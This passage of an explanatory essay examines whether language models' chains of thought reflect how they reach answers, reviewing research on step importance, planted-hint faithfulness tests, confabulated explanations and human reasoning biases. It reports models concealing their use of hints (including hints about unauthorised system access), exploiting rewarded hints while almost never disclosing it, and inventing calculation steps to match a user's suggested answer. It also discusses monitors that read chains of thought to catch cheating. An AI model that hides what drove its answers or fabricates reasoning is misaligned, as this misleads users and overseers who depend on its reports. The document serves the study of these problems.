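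Many steps scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering them changed the probability by an average of half a percentage point or less. On a standard set of competition problems, such steps made up nearly 60% of the chain of thought in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. They included calculations and self-checks, and were mixed in with steps that had a large effect.

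The method probably undercounts useful steps, though. If a problem takes 40 steps and the researchers alter the third, the model can't give the final answer at that point anyway, so the probability of that answer is low with or without the change. Everything the model writes afterwards may still depend on that step. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average, which is consistent with this problem, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

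They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked for the answer again. Accuracy hardly fell, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. This shows that the scores reflect real differences in how much the answer depends on each step. But the model may have needed the deleted steps to work out results that the remaining steps already contained.

Training a model to write less is a better test of how much of the text it needs. After Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains, its average response on the competition problems fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. They describe this as a 66% reduction, but those figures give a reduction of a third. At least a third of the original text was therefore unnecessary for this model on these problems.

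Another method is to delete a sentence, have the model write the rest again many times, and count how often it reaches a different answer. This would reveal an early step that shapes the later ones. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues credit work of this kind, including Bogdan and colleagues' *Thought anchors* (2025), with finding which sentences an answer depends on, but note that it can take too much compute for very large models and very long chains.

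### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at different places in their chains of thought and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a small network called a probe to the model's internal states, made the model answer immediately, and gave another language model only the text so far.

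On general exam questions, which mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer before the model had written anything. In 215 of the 522 R1 chains, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence stayed the same throughout.

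On graduate-level science questions, however, all three predictions started close to chance and improved together as R1 wrote more, which suggests that R1 was working out the answer as it went along. GPT-OSS showed the same difference between easy and hard questions, but less clearly, because even on the hard ones, predictions from its internal states were noticeably ahead of those from its text.

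An answer that a probe can read early in the reasoning may still change. On a question about Python, R1 first favoured the answer that was right for version 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about version 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Similarly, when a person writes out a check of a remembered answer, the check usually changes nothing but occasionally catches a mistake.

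Remarks such as "wait" and "aha" seem to have some connection to what happens inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that R1 reconsidered, backtracked or suddenly realised something 4.5 times per 100 steps in ordinary chains and 2.0 times in chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout. They take this as evidence that the remarks are genuine. But if the probe is right about the high-confidence chains, R1 still wrote reconsiderations in them when it had nothing to reconsider. The researchers couldn't establish whether the internal change or the remark came first. The change tended to come before the remark in R1's answers to exam questions and after it in GPT-OSS, but both patterns depended on how they defined a change.

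This fits with where a chain of thought improves accuracy. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 tests in which the large gains were mostly in mathematics and symbolic logic. In other subjects the gains were much smaller, and the steps sometimes made the answers worse.

### Idle steps and false steps

A step is idle if changing it doesn't change the answer, and a true step can be idle. Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in a model's earlier working but left a correct self-check in place. In some cases the model still gave the wrong answer that followed from the altered numbers, despite the check. A false step can also have a large effect on the answer, as the 20% in the television problem did.

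It is risky to judge an answer by reading its chain of thought. A reader may reject the answer because of an error it never depended on, or trust it because the steps look right, even though the model reached it in some other way. When the models from Kambhampati's lab wrote invalid steps and still got the right solution, the errors may have had no effect on the answer, or two of them may have cancelled out, and nobody could tell which from the text alone.

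Researchers can also change whether a model uses a step by altering its internal states. Zhao and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. They then added this difference to the states at correct self-checks that were in the model's input but that it had ignored. At the most effective layer, this led the model to follow the check and correct its answer in about half the cases.

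## Whether models report truly how they reached an answer

A model can use its written steps and still misdescribe how it got its answer. It can also add numbers without writing any steps and make some up afterwards. Researchers at Anthropic found a case of this when they traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59 in a single forward pass.

The network used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum. Its parts that responded to numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a part that represents sums near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. It detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and a kind of memorised addition table supplied a 5. Of the numbers near 92, only 95 ends in 5, so the model wrote 95.

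When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, but they had found no carrying in its computation. The reply was a confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that does not describe the real cause. The model learned to explain sums from texts written by people, many of whom use the school method. It learned separately how to do sums, and nothing made its explanations match the method it uses.

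The researchers did the tracing on a second network, which they had trained to imitate the model while keeping its parts readable. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that an explanation taken from such a substitute holds for the original only if the two work alike. To check this, the researchers who did the tracing also intervened in the original model. The same addition table is active when the model completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When they replaced 6 + 9 with 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

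The question was slightly ambiguous, though. Someone who asks "how did you get that?" may only want to see a method, and the school method is a good answer.

### Planting a hint

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so this might seem a better record of how it reached the answer than an explanation it gives afterwards. Many researchers treat chain of thought as such a record. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 do.

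The usual test is to plant a hint:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer, say D.
2. They ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer.
4. They check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought.

The result is a simple share:

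faithfulness rate = changed answers with the hint mentioned ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers change to the hinted option, and the model mentions the hint in 50 of those 200, a rate of 25%. The other 800 answers don't count, because the hint didn't change them and so there was no influence to report.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which predates reasoning models. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues biased models in several ways, such as arranging the answers to the worked examples in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention why. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* says this refutes a naive picture in which the question affects the answer only through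 the written steps, and questions why anyone would have expected language models to fit that picture.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic ran the test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed its answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. In one of the more troubling types of hint, the prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, gave the answer, and let the model decide whether to use it. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and R1 19%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives rates of 20% for Claude and 29% for R1 across potentially harmful prompts in general, so Claude must have mentioned the other harmful hints much less often.

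The chains that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. Both models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

### Working backwards from the answer

Leaving out a hint differs somewhat from making something up. A student who gets a tip from a friend and then writes a sound argument for answer C has told the examiner nothing false about C. But models also invent steps, and Anthropic's researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku doing so.

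The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't work out that cosine directly. The prompt said that the user had done the calculation by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from this answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model wrote steps that led to that one. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which it could work out, the model calculated properly and got the right result whatever answer the user suggested.

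The final answer followed from the 0.8, so researchers who altered that number would probably have seen the answer change, and might have concluded that the chain was sound. The report was still false, because the model had chosen the number to fit the user's answer and presented it as the result of a calculation.

A model might also settle on an answer first and then truthfully write down why. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the conclusion is fixed is not necessarily unfaithful.

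### Contradictory answers without a hint

Few users plant wrong answers in their questions, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reports using questions without planted answers. They asked models to compare two things, such as the areas of two towns, then asked again with the names swapped. A model that answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" must be wrong at least once.

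The researchers collected ten chains of thought for each question in 7,400 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model answered one question correctly at least 50 percentage points more often than the other, and if its mistakes matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that topic.

In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films. It answered yes 25 times out of 25 with the films in one order and 23 times out of 25 with them swapped, and it gave different dates for a film whose release date it didn't know. In another case, a model changed how it judged whether one county was north of another. It required the first county to lie north of every part of the second when that supported its answer, and otherwise compared their main latitudes.

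Arcuschin and colleagues think that the wording of a question inclines the model towards yes or no, and that the model then builds an argument for that answer. They acknowledge that the wording may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then lead to the answer. In that case, the chain of thought would accurately describe how the model reached its answer from poorly recalled facts. However, they could partly detect the leaning in the model's internal states before it had written any reasoning, which counts against this second explanation.

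The rates differ greatly between versions of the paper. The first version reported 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1, and noted that many of the questions were ambiguous. A later version reports 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o and 0.14% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 13.49% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The strongest models of 2025 seem to have rarely rationalised on questions like these.

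Raising the limit on thinking tokens didn't always help. In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 1,024 tokens often declined to answer because it lacked information. With a limit of 64,000, it declined much less often and sometimes made up a reason to answer yes or no.

Arcuschin and colleagues also count it as unfaithful when a model corrects a mistake without mentioning it. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the nonsensical equation y = 2 × y and later used the correct value of y without acknowledging the error. This may be much less serious. A person who writes the wrong letter and continues with the right one has made a writing error, but the rest of their account of the method is true.

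### Twelve open models

In *Lie to Me*, Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When models changed their answers after a hint, the rate at which they acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

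The models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others, so a model's overall rate can differ greatly from its rate for a particular kind. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer and 53.9% of those that came from a professor. Young also cites a study of R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

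Users often see only the final answer, which contains less than the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) studied 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a wrong hint, searching the chain of thought and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
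| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its chains of thought contained such words in 93.0% of cases, but none of its 819 answers did.

Matching words is a crude way to detect mentions of a hint. For hints hidden in a question's metadata, one of the words was "source", which a model could easily write when answering a question about energy or history. Chance matches are also far more likely in chains of thought, which run to thousands of words, than in short answers, so the real gap between the two may be smaller. But chance matches can't easily explain why some models repeated the hint in most of their answers and GPT-OSS never did.

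### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

By one of Young's counts, R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, almost twice as often as in Anthropic's experiment. The two studies used different prompts and versions of the model, but part of the difference may come from their criteria for what counts as an acknowledgment.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models, which judged the cases the search had missed, raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. (Young's own rates by type of hint imply about 82% for the phrase search, not 74.4%, so that figure is doubtful. The other two add up.)

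The methods disagreed most about the hints attributed to a professor. The panel's method counted 97.3% of those chains as faithful, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted 53.9%. There were 883 cases that only the panel's method accepted and 2 that only Claude accepted. A model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. For example, it might write that the professor suggests C, say it will check for itself, and then produce an argument for C that it would never have made without the hint.

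Young measures the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases. If each had labeled cases "faithful" at random, but as often as it actually did, they would have agreed in 53.7%. So κ is (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06, which is barely better than chance.

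The choice of method also changed how the models ranked for faithfulness. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young doesn't say which method is right. The question put to Claude is a closer test of faithfulness, because a faithful report has to name the hint as a cause. But that method relies more on another language model's judgment.

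### What an unfaithful chain can still reveal

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that these experiments set the wrong standard for anyone who mainly wants to catch bad behaviour. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model uses when a task is too hard for a single forward pass. Anthropic's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything, but a behaviour that needs the scratchpad should leave some trace there.

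To test this, METR wrote 131 clues, many of which took some work to decipher. One gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. METR attached the clues to mathematics problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts. The problems had no answer options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. This avoided a problem with the multiple-choice version, where a model may switch to the hinted option by luck.

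METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This meets only the relaxed definition, because the model shows the calculation but invents the dream.

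The models were unreliable under the strict definition, even with complex clues. Under the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among the 21,272 it examined in which the model needed written steps to use the clue.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem and the model's output, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and did nearly as well when the clue was simple and the chain of thought was often unfaithful. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a chain that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without showing how is suspicious whatever else it contains.

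The detector also correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs with no clue, a false alarm rate of 3.8%. That rate matters if cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs involved cheating, the detector would flag about 99 of them and about 376 of the others, so only about one in five flagged runs would involve cheating.

METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. Its results support reading chains of thought to find out what a model did, but give much less support to accepting the model's account of why.

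### Why rewarding answers does not reward true reports

Suppose the checker used in reinforcement learning has a bug that makes it accept answer C, which is wrong, and the model can see from the prompt that C will be accepted. The model answers C in two responses, but in one it writes that the checker accepts C, and in the other it invents an argument for C. Both responses get the same reward and therefore the same advantage, so training makes both more probable without favouring the true report.

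Anthropic trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded them for following the hints. The models learned to exploit the hints in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. In one example Anthropic describes, a question about what increases the risk of cancer, the rewarded answer was fish. The model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

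Anthropic had hoped that training a model on harder problems would make its written reasoning more faithful, because the model would have to rely on that reasoning more. Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

Young suggests that training on final answers also explains why models mention hints in the chain of thought but not in the answer. He proposes that mentioning a hint helps the model work out the answer, and might look suspicious in the answer itself. But a checker that scores only correctness wouldn't penalize an answer for looking suspicious. If Young is right about why models leave hints out, some other part of training, such as people's ratings of responses, must have discouraged mentioning them.

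Asking models to disclose hints can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, instructed models to look for hints and report them. They did so every time in the main experiment, but when the question contained no hint, they still reported one in 68.2% of 220 trials. Their accuracy also fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they followed wrong hints more often. Rewarding models for mentioning hints could also teach them to make false reports. To reward only true reports, developers would have to know what caused each answer, which they usually don't outside experiments with planted hints.

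### What models can detect about themselves

A model may misreport how it reached an answer because it leaves out something it could have reported, or because it has no access to the cause. Mehta tried to separate the two by asking 11 models, after they had answered, whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hints in only 20.7% of trials, but when asked, they reported noticing them in 99.4%. The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the models ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%.

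The evidence doesn't establish Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The original question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint by rereading it, and the follow-up question encouraged a yes. A model may also be able to find the hint in the text without being able to report how it affected the answer.

Models do have some knowledge of themselves. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict to some extent whether they will answer a question correctly. Anthropic's researchers found part of a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, some parts of the network push the model towards saying that it can't answer, but a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't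 recognise. When the researchers activated the parts that signal a known name, the model gave a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

The mechanism also has limits. The model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suspect that his name was familiar enough to suppress the apology for not knowing, even though the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote. If so, the model was using a name's familiarity as a rule of thumb for whether it had learned the facts about that person.

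Reports about less factual states, such as discomfort, are easier to influence. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task in which a system rejected every submission for a new reason. The models had to rate their discomfort from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal strain but did nothing. After using it, they rated their discomfort 1.17 points lower on average. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore such wording.

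Part of the drop may have come from timing, because the models were told in the description to use the tool when strain was high, and high ratings tend to fall back anyway. The ratings didn't track how the job was going, but that doesn't prove the reports were false. Szeider acknowledges that the wording might have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly, much as a sugar pill can make a person feel better.

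Another approach avoids asking the model at all. In a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, one copy of a model turns an internal state into a short English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the state from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt state ÷ error of always guessing the average state)

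Anthropic's versions recover about 0.6 to 0.8. But Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a state without being true of it. For example, a waiter sent to "the woman with the umbrella" will find the right table even if she is holding a rolled-up map.

The objection is sound, but it applies more to the score than to the best uses of the method. While one model was writing a couplet, it intended, according to the description, to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt a state from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two states. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which shows that the state affected the choice of word. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests leave open what kind of state it is. For example, when a description says that a model believes it is being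 tested, the same evidence would fit a state that only registers artificial-looking prompts.

### What follows from a false report

The model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't show that it failed to reason. It had reached 95 by combining two partial results before anyone asked for an explanation. Even a model that hides its use of a hint may have made a reasonable inference, such as that professors are usually right about their subject and this professor says C, so the answer is probably C. In that case the fault is in the explanation, which leaves out a premise and perhaps gives a bad argument instead.

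Claude said it had carried the 1 after adding with an estimate and a memorised table, so we can't learn from its report which method it used. If models' reports were reliable, that claim would be a good reason to think the model has a general procedure for addition. To find out which method a model used, researchers have to change the numbers in the problem or look inside the network.

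## How human reasoning and human explanations compare

People also misreport how they reached an answer and rely on shortcuts that work only some of the time. Millière and Buckner describe a common reply to anyone who points out a language model's reasoning errors, which is that people make similar errors and everyone agrees that people can reason. The strength of this reply depends on how similar the errors are. Psychologists had studied the human errors for decades before language models existed.

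### Believable conclusions

Suppose that no addictive things are inexpensive, but some cigarettes are inexpensive. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but the premises could also hold in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students four problems of this kind, each inside a passage of about 80 words that read like a news article. The students had to assume that the passage was true and say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. This is the share who said it did:

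| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, but only 27% of the time when they conflicted. Psychologists call this belief bias. It was strongest for believable conclusions, where validity made no difference. Validity mattered when the conclusion was unbelievable, so the students may have examined an argument closely only when they disliked its conclusion.

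The earlier sample was small, but *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found the effect again with 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

Some psychologists thought that people in such experiments were reasoning well from premises they had misread. For example, many people take "All A are B" to mean that all B are A as well. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning* (Revlin, Leirer and colleagues, 1980), rational rules applied to people's own readings of the premises accounted for 80% of their decisions. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises such as "No A are B" and "Some C are B", which mean the same when reversed. They still found a large bias, so this kind of misreading can't be the whole explanation.

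### Four cards

In the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which ones they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct answer is D and 7, because the rule is false if the D doesn't have a 3 behind it or if the 7 has a D behind it. People tend to choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions, even though nothing behind the 3 could break the rule.

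Fewer than 10% of people chose the right cards in the original research on the selection task, according to the teaching site InThinking. Expertise helps, but mathematics students and academic mathematicians still got it right less than half the time in a study cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) summarises a review of 228 experiments, which concludes that people choose the matching cards by intuition and cards that could refute the rule by deliberation.

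People do far better when the content is familiar. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. Each card stood for a customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age. Nautilus reports that 75% of people correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the customer who was too young.

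The bar version is a slightly different problem. The police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, whereas the person with the letters has to find out whether the rule is true. People may also simply remember what bar staff check. Some psychologists have argued that familiar content helps only when it brings the right answer to mind, which is close to what Kambhampati says about language models.

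### When a shortcut is rational

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the settings where people use it, even if it would fail on problems a logician could invent. He calls this ecological rationality. In one of his examples, people judge which of two cities is larger by picking the one they have heard of. This often works because people talk more about large cities, but it fails when the familiar one is a small town famous for a disaster.

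Belief bias can be defended in the same way. Outside a laboratory, people usually want to know whether a conclusion is true, and a bad argument for a true conclusion does them little harm. Suppose someone hears 100 arguments and has time to check 20. Eighty have believable conclusions, 4 of them false, and 20 have surprising conclusions, 14 of them false. If a check always exposes a false conclusion, checking the surprising ones catches 14 of the 18 false conclusions. Checking 20 at random would catch between 3 and 4 on average.

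The shortcut doesn't work in Evans's experiment, however, because the students had to judge whether the conclusion followed. Gigerenzer's argument supports having the shortcut, but someone who uses it where it doesn't fit still gets the wrong answer.

The defence could also apply to language models. A shortcut that predicts most of the training text well suits that text, but whether it suits users' questions depends on how closely those questions resemble the text.

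### The same effects in models

Lampinen and colleagues compared people and models directly by writing new problems and giving them to both. The models included DeepMind's Chinchilla, several versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

The easiest task asked people and models to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then". Both mostly gave the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles, and content had little effect on their accuracy. On syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable. People found the Wason task hardest, and overall did no better than if they had picked two cards at random. The models were more accurate than people on this task, and both did better when the rules were realistic. On the first two tasks, the models were less confident about the problems that took people longer.

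Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The models may have copied mistakes from text written by people, or people and models may have developed the same habit separately, because most of what either encounters is believable, so expecting believable conclusions usually works. If the models copied the mistakes, the resemblance is weak evidence that their processes are like ours.

Those models are old, and the best newer ones show almost no belief bias on short syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 100% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% of the time when they conflicted. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 85.3% and 53.6%.

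The scores of the weaker models are hard to interpret, though. Half the syllogisms used made-up words, and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most of the problems where logic and belief conflicted were valid arguments, and most of those where they agreed were invalid. Based on the totals, a program that rejected every argument would score 78% when logic and belief agreed and 26% when they conflicted. That gap would look like a very large belief bias, even though the program has no beliefs. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest measured bias, accepted only 16% of valid arguments, so much of its score probably reflects a tendency to reject arguments. This problem doesn't affect the best models, which got nearly everything right in both groups.

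Newer models still show bias on less clear-cut problems. *DERELAB* (2026) tests what models do when new evidence counts against a conclusion they would otherwise draw, as when someone assumes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. Models favoured their earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Several often recognised that the evidence weakened the conclusion but said in the same response that the conclusion still followed. Qwen3-32B showed less bias when it wrote out extended reasoning first.

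Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, looked for another well-known human bias, taking more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. In one scenario, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game and three options:

- a certain advantage of 0.5 points
- a 50% chance of 1 point
- a 25% chance of 2 points

Each option is worth 0.5 points on average. When the game was tied, five models, two of them reasoning models, chose the safe option 89% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind and the same numbers referred to points the opponent wouldn't score, they chose the riskiest option 86% of the time.

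But a coach wants to win, whatever the average number of points. In a tied game, any certain lead is enough, and a team 15 points behind has nothing to lose by gambling. So the models' choices in this scenario may have been sensible. In a scenario about changing careers, the models took fewer risks when facing a loss, the reverse of the human bias. When Payne gave two of the models only the numbers, the effect disappeared.

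### Explaining a choice after making it

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their judgments. In their best-known example, shoppers judged which of several identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, was best. They tended to prefer those on the right, but when asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and not their position. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by giving a reason that would plausibly lead someone to make it.

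Claude's claim that it had carried the 1 fits this description well. Like the shoppers, Claude gave an explanation that would have been reasonable for somebody else. The shoppers also didn't mention position, much as a model sometimes doesn't mention a planted hint.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People failed to notice most of the swaps and explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

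A researcher could run a similar test on a model by editing its answer in the conversation before asking for its reasons. But a model that defended the edited answer would be in a different position from the people in the experiment, who had seen both faces and chosen one a moment earlier. The model would have no record of its original answer when it read the edited conversation, so it could notice the change only if the new answer seemed wrong or out of character.

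People's explanations sometimes reflect how they reasoned. Evans and colleagues also asked their students to explain each answer, with the problem still in front of them. When an argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 6 of the 11 students who accepted it mentioned both relevant premises, compared with 2 of the 13 who rejected it. Eight of those 13 brought up irrelevant information, from the passage or from outside it. These eight may have thought their reasons were good, but their explanations showed that they hadn't relied on the argument. Evans and colleagues read some of the explanations as rationalisations and others as records of real reasoning from premises to conclusion.

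### Thinking aloud

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say about their thinking depends on when and how researchers ask. People who think aloud while solving a problem only have to put into words what they are already attending to, whereas people who explain a finished answer have to remember what they did or infer it. Ericsson and Simon therefore considered thinking aloud much more trustworthy, though it misses anything the person isn't attending to. This is compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's findings, because a shopper who never attended to the position of the stockings couldn't have mentioned it during or after choosing.

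Evans and colleagues found the argument persuasive. In an earlier study using another reasoning task, people had given logical-sounding justifications for choices that seemed to come from a bias. Evans and colleagues thought this might have happened because the researchers had asked for justifications. So in their second experiment, they had some students explain their answers afterwards, some think aloud, and some say nothing. Across their experiments, people whose reports went from premises to conclusion showed little belief bias, but they did show some, so even a report that describes real reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer.

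When a chain of thought helps a model, it is like working on paper, where the next step depends on what is already written down. Without it, the model often gets a different answer. A chain of thought also looks more like thinking aloud than like explaining afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer, but a person who thinks aloud would mostly have the same thoughts in silence.

A chain of thought also doesn't necessarily produce the answer that follows it. On easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 often seemed to have its answer before it wrote anything, so its text resembles an explanation of a finished answer. On harder questions, the text is much more like working a problem out on paper.

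### The parity argument

The reply that people have the same faults is an argument from parity:

1. People judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion, fail at simple logical tasks when the content is unfamiliar, and misreport why they chose what they chose.
2. People can nevertheless reason.
3. So having these faults doesn't show that something can't reason.
4. Language models have these faults.
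5. So these faults don't show that language models can't reason.

If models and people have the same faults, this argument removes one objection to the claim that models reason, but it gives no positive evidence that they do. A calculator with a broken key sometimes gives wrong answers, as people do, but this isn't evidence that the calculator thinks.

Making the same mistakes as people doesn't show that models think in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model could have copied the mistakes, or learned the same habit by a different process.

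The second premise is also easy to misuse. People count as reasoners because of other things they do, such as finding proofs and repairing boilers. A student who accepts an invalid argument only because its conclusion is true may not be reasoning from the premises on that occasion. The fact that people do this too doesn't make it reasoning, whether a student or a model does it.

Millière and Buckner, drawing on Shea, suggest that human concepts support both associations specific to their content and rules that ignore it. On this account, belief bias occurs when an association interferes with a rule. The parity argument is then most useful when there is separate evidence that a model also has the rule. Without that evidence, we can't rule out that the model has only the associations.

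### Whether people can ignore content when they try

One proposed difference is that people can apply a rule whatever the content, if they make the effort. The evidence for this is weak. Evans's students were told to take their time and be sure of their answers, but they still accepted 92% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. In Lampinen and colleagues' version of the Wason task, the slowest 15% of people, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance only when the rule was realistic.

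The best models in Poddar and colleagues' tests judged arguments consistently, largely regardless of content, as people supposedly can. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on the meaningful and made-up versions of an argument 99.2% of the time, and it never called an invalid argument valid. A mechanism like the syllogism circuit in GPT-2, which might also complete invalid arguments, couldn't have done this alone. The tests used short syllogisms based on ones from published psychology studies, so the result may not extend to longer or less familiar arguments.

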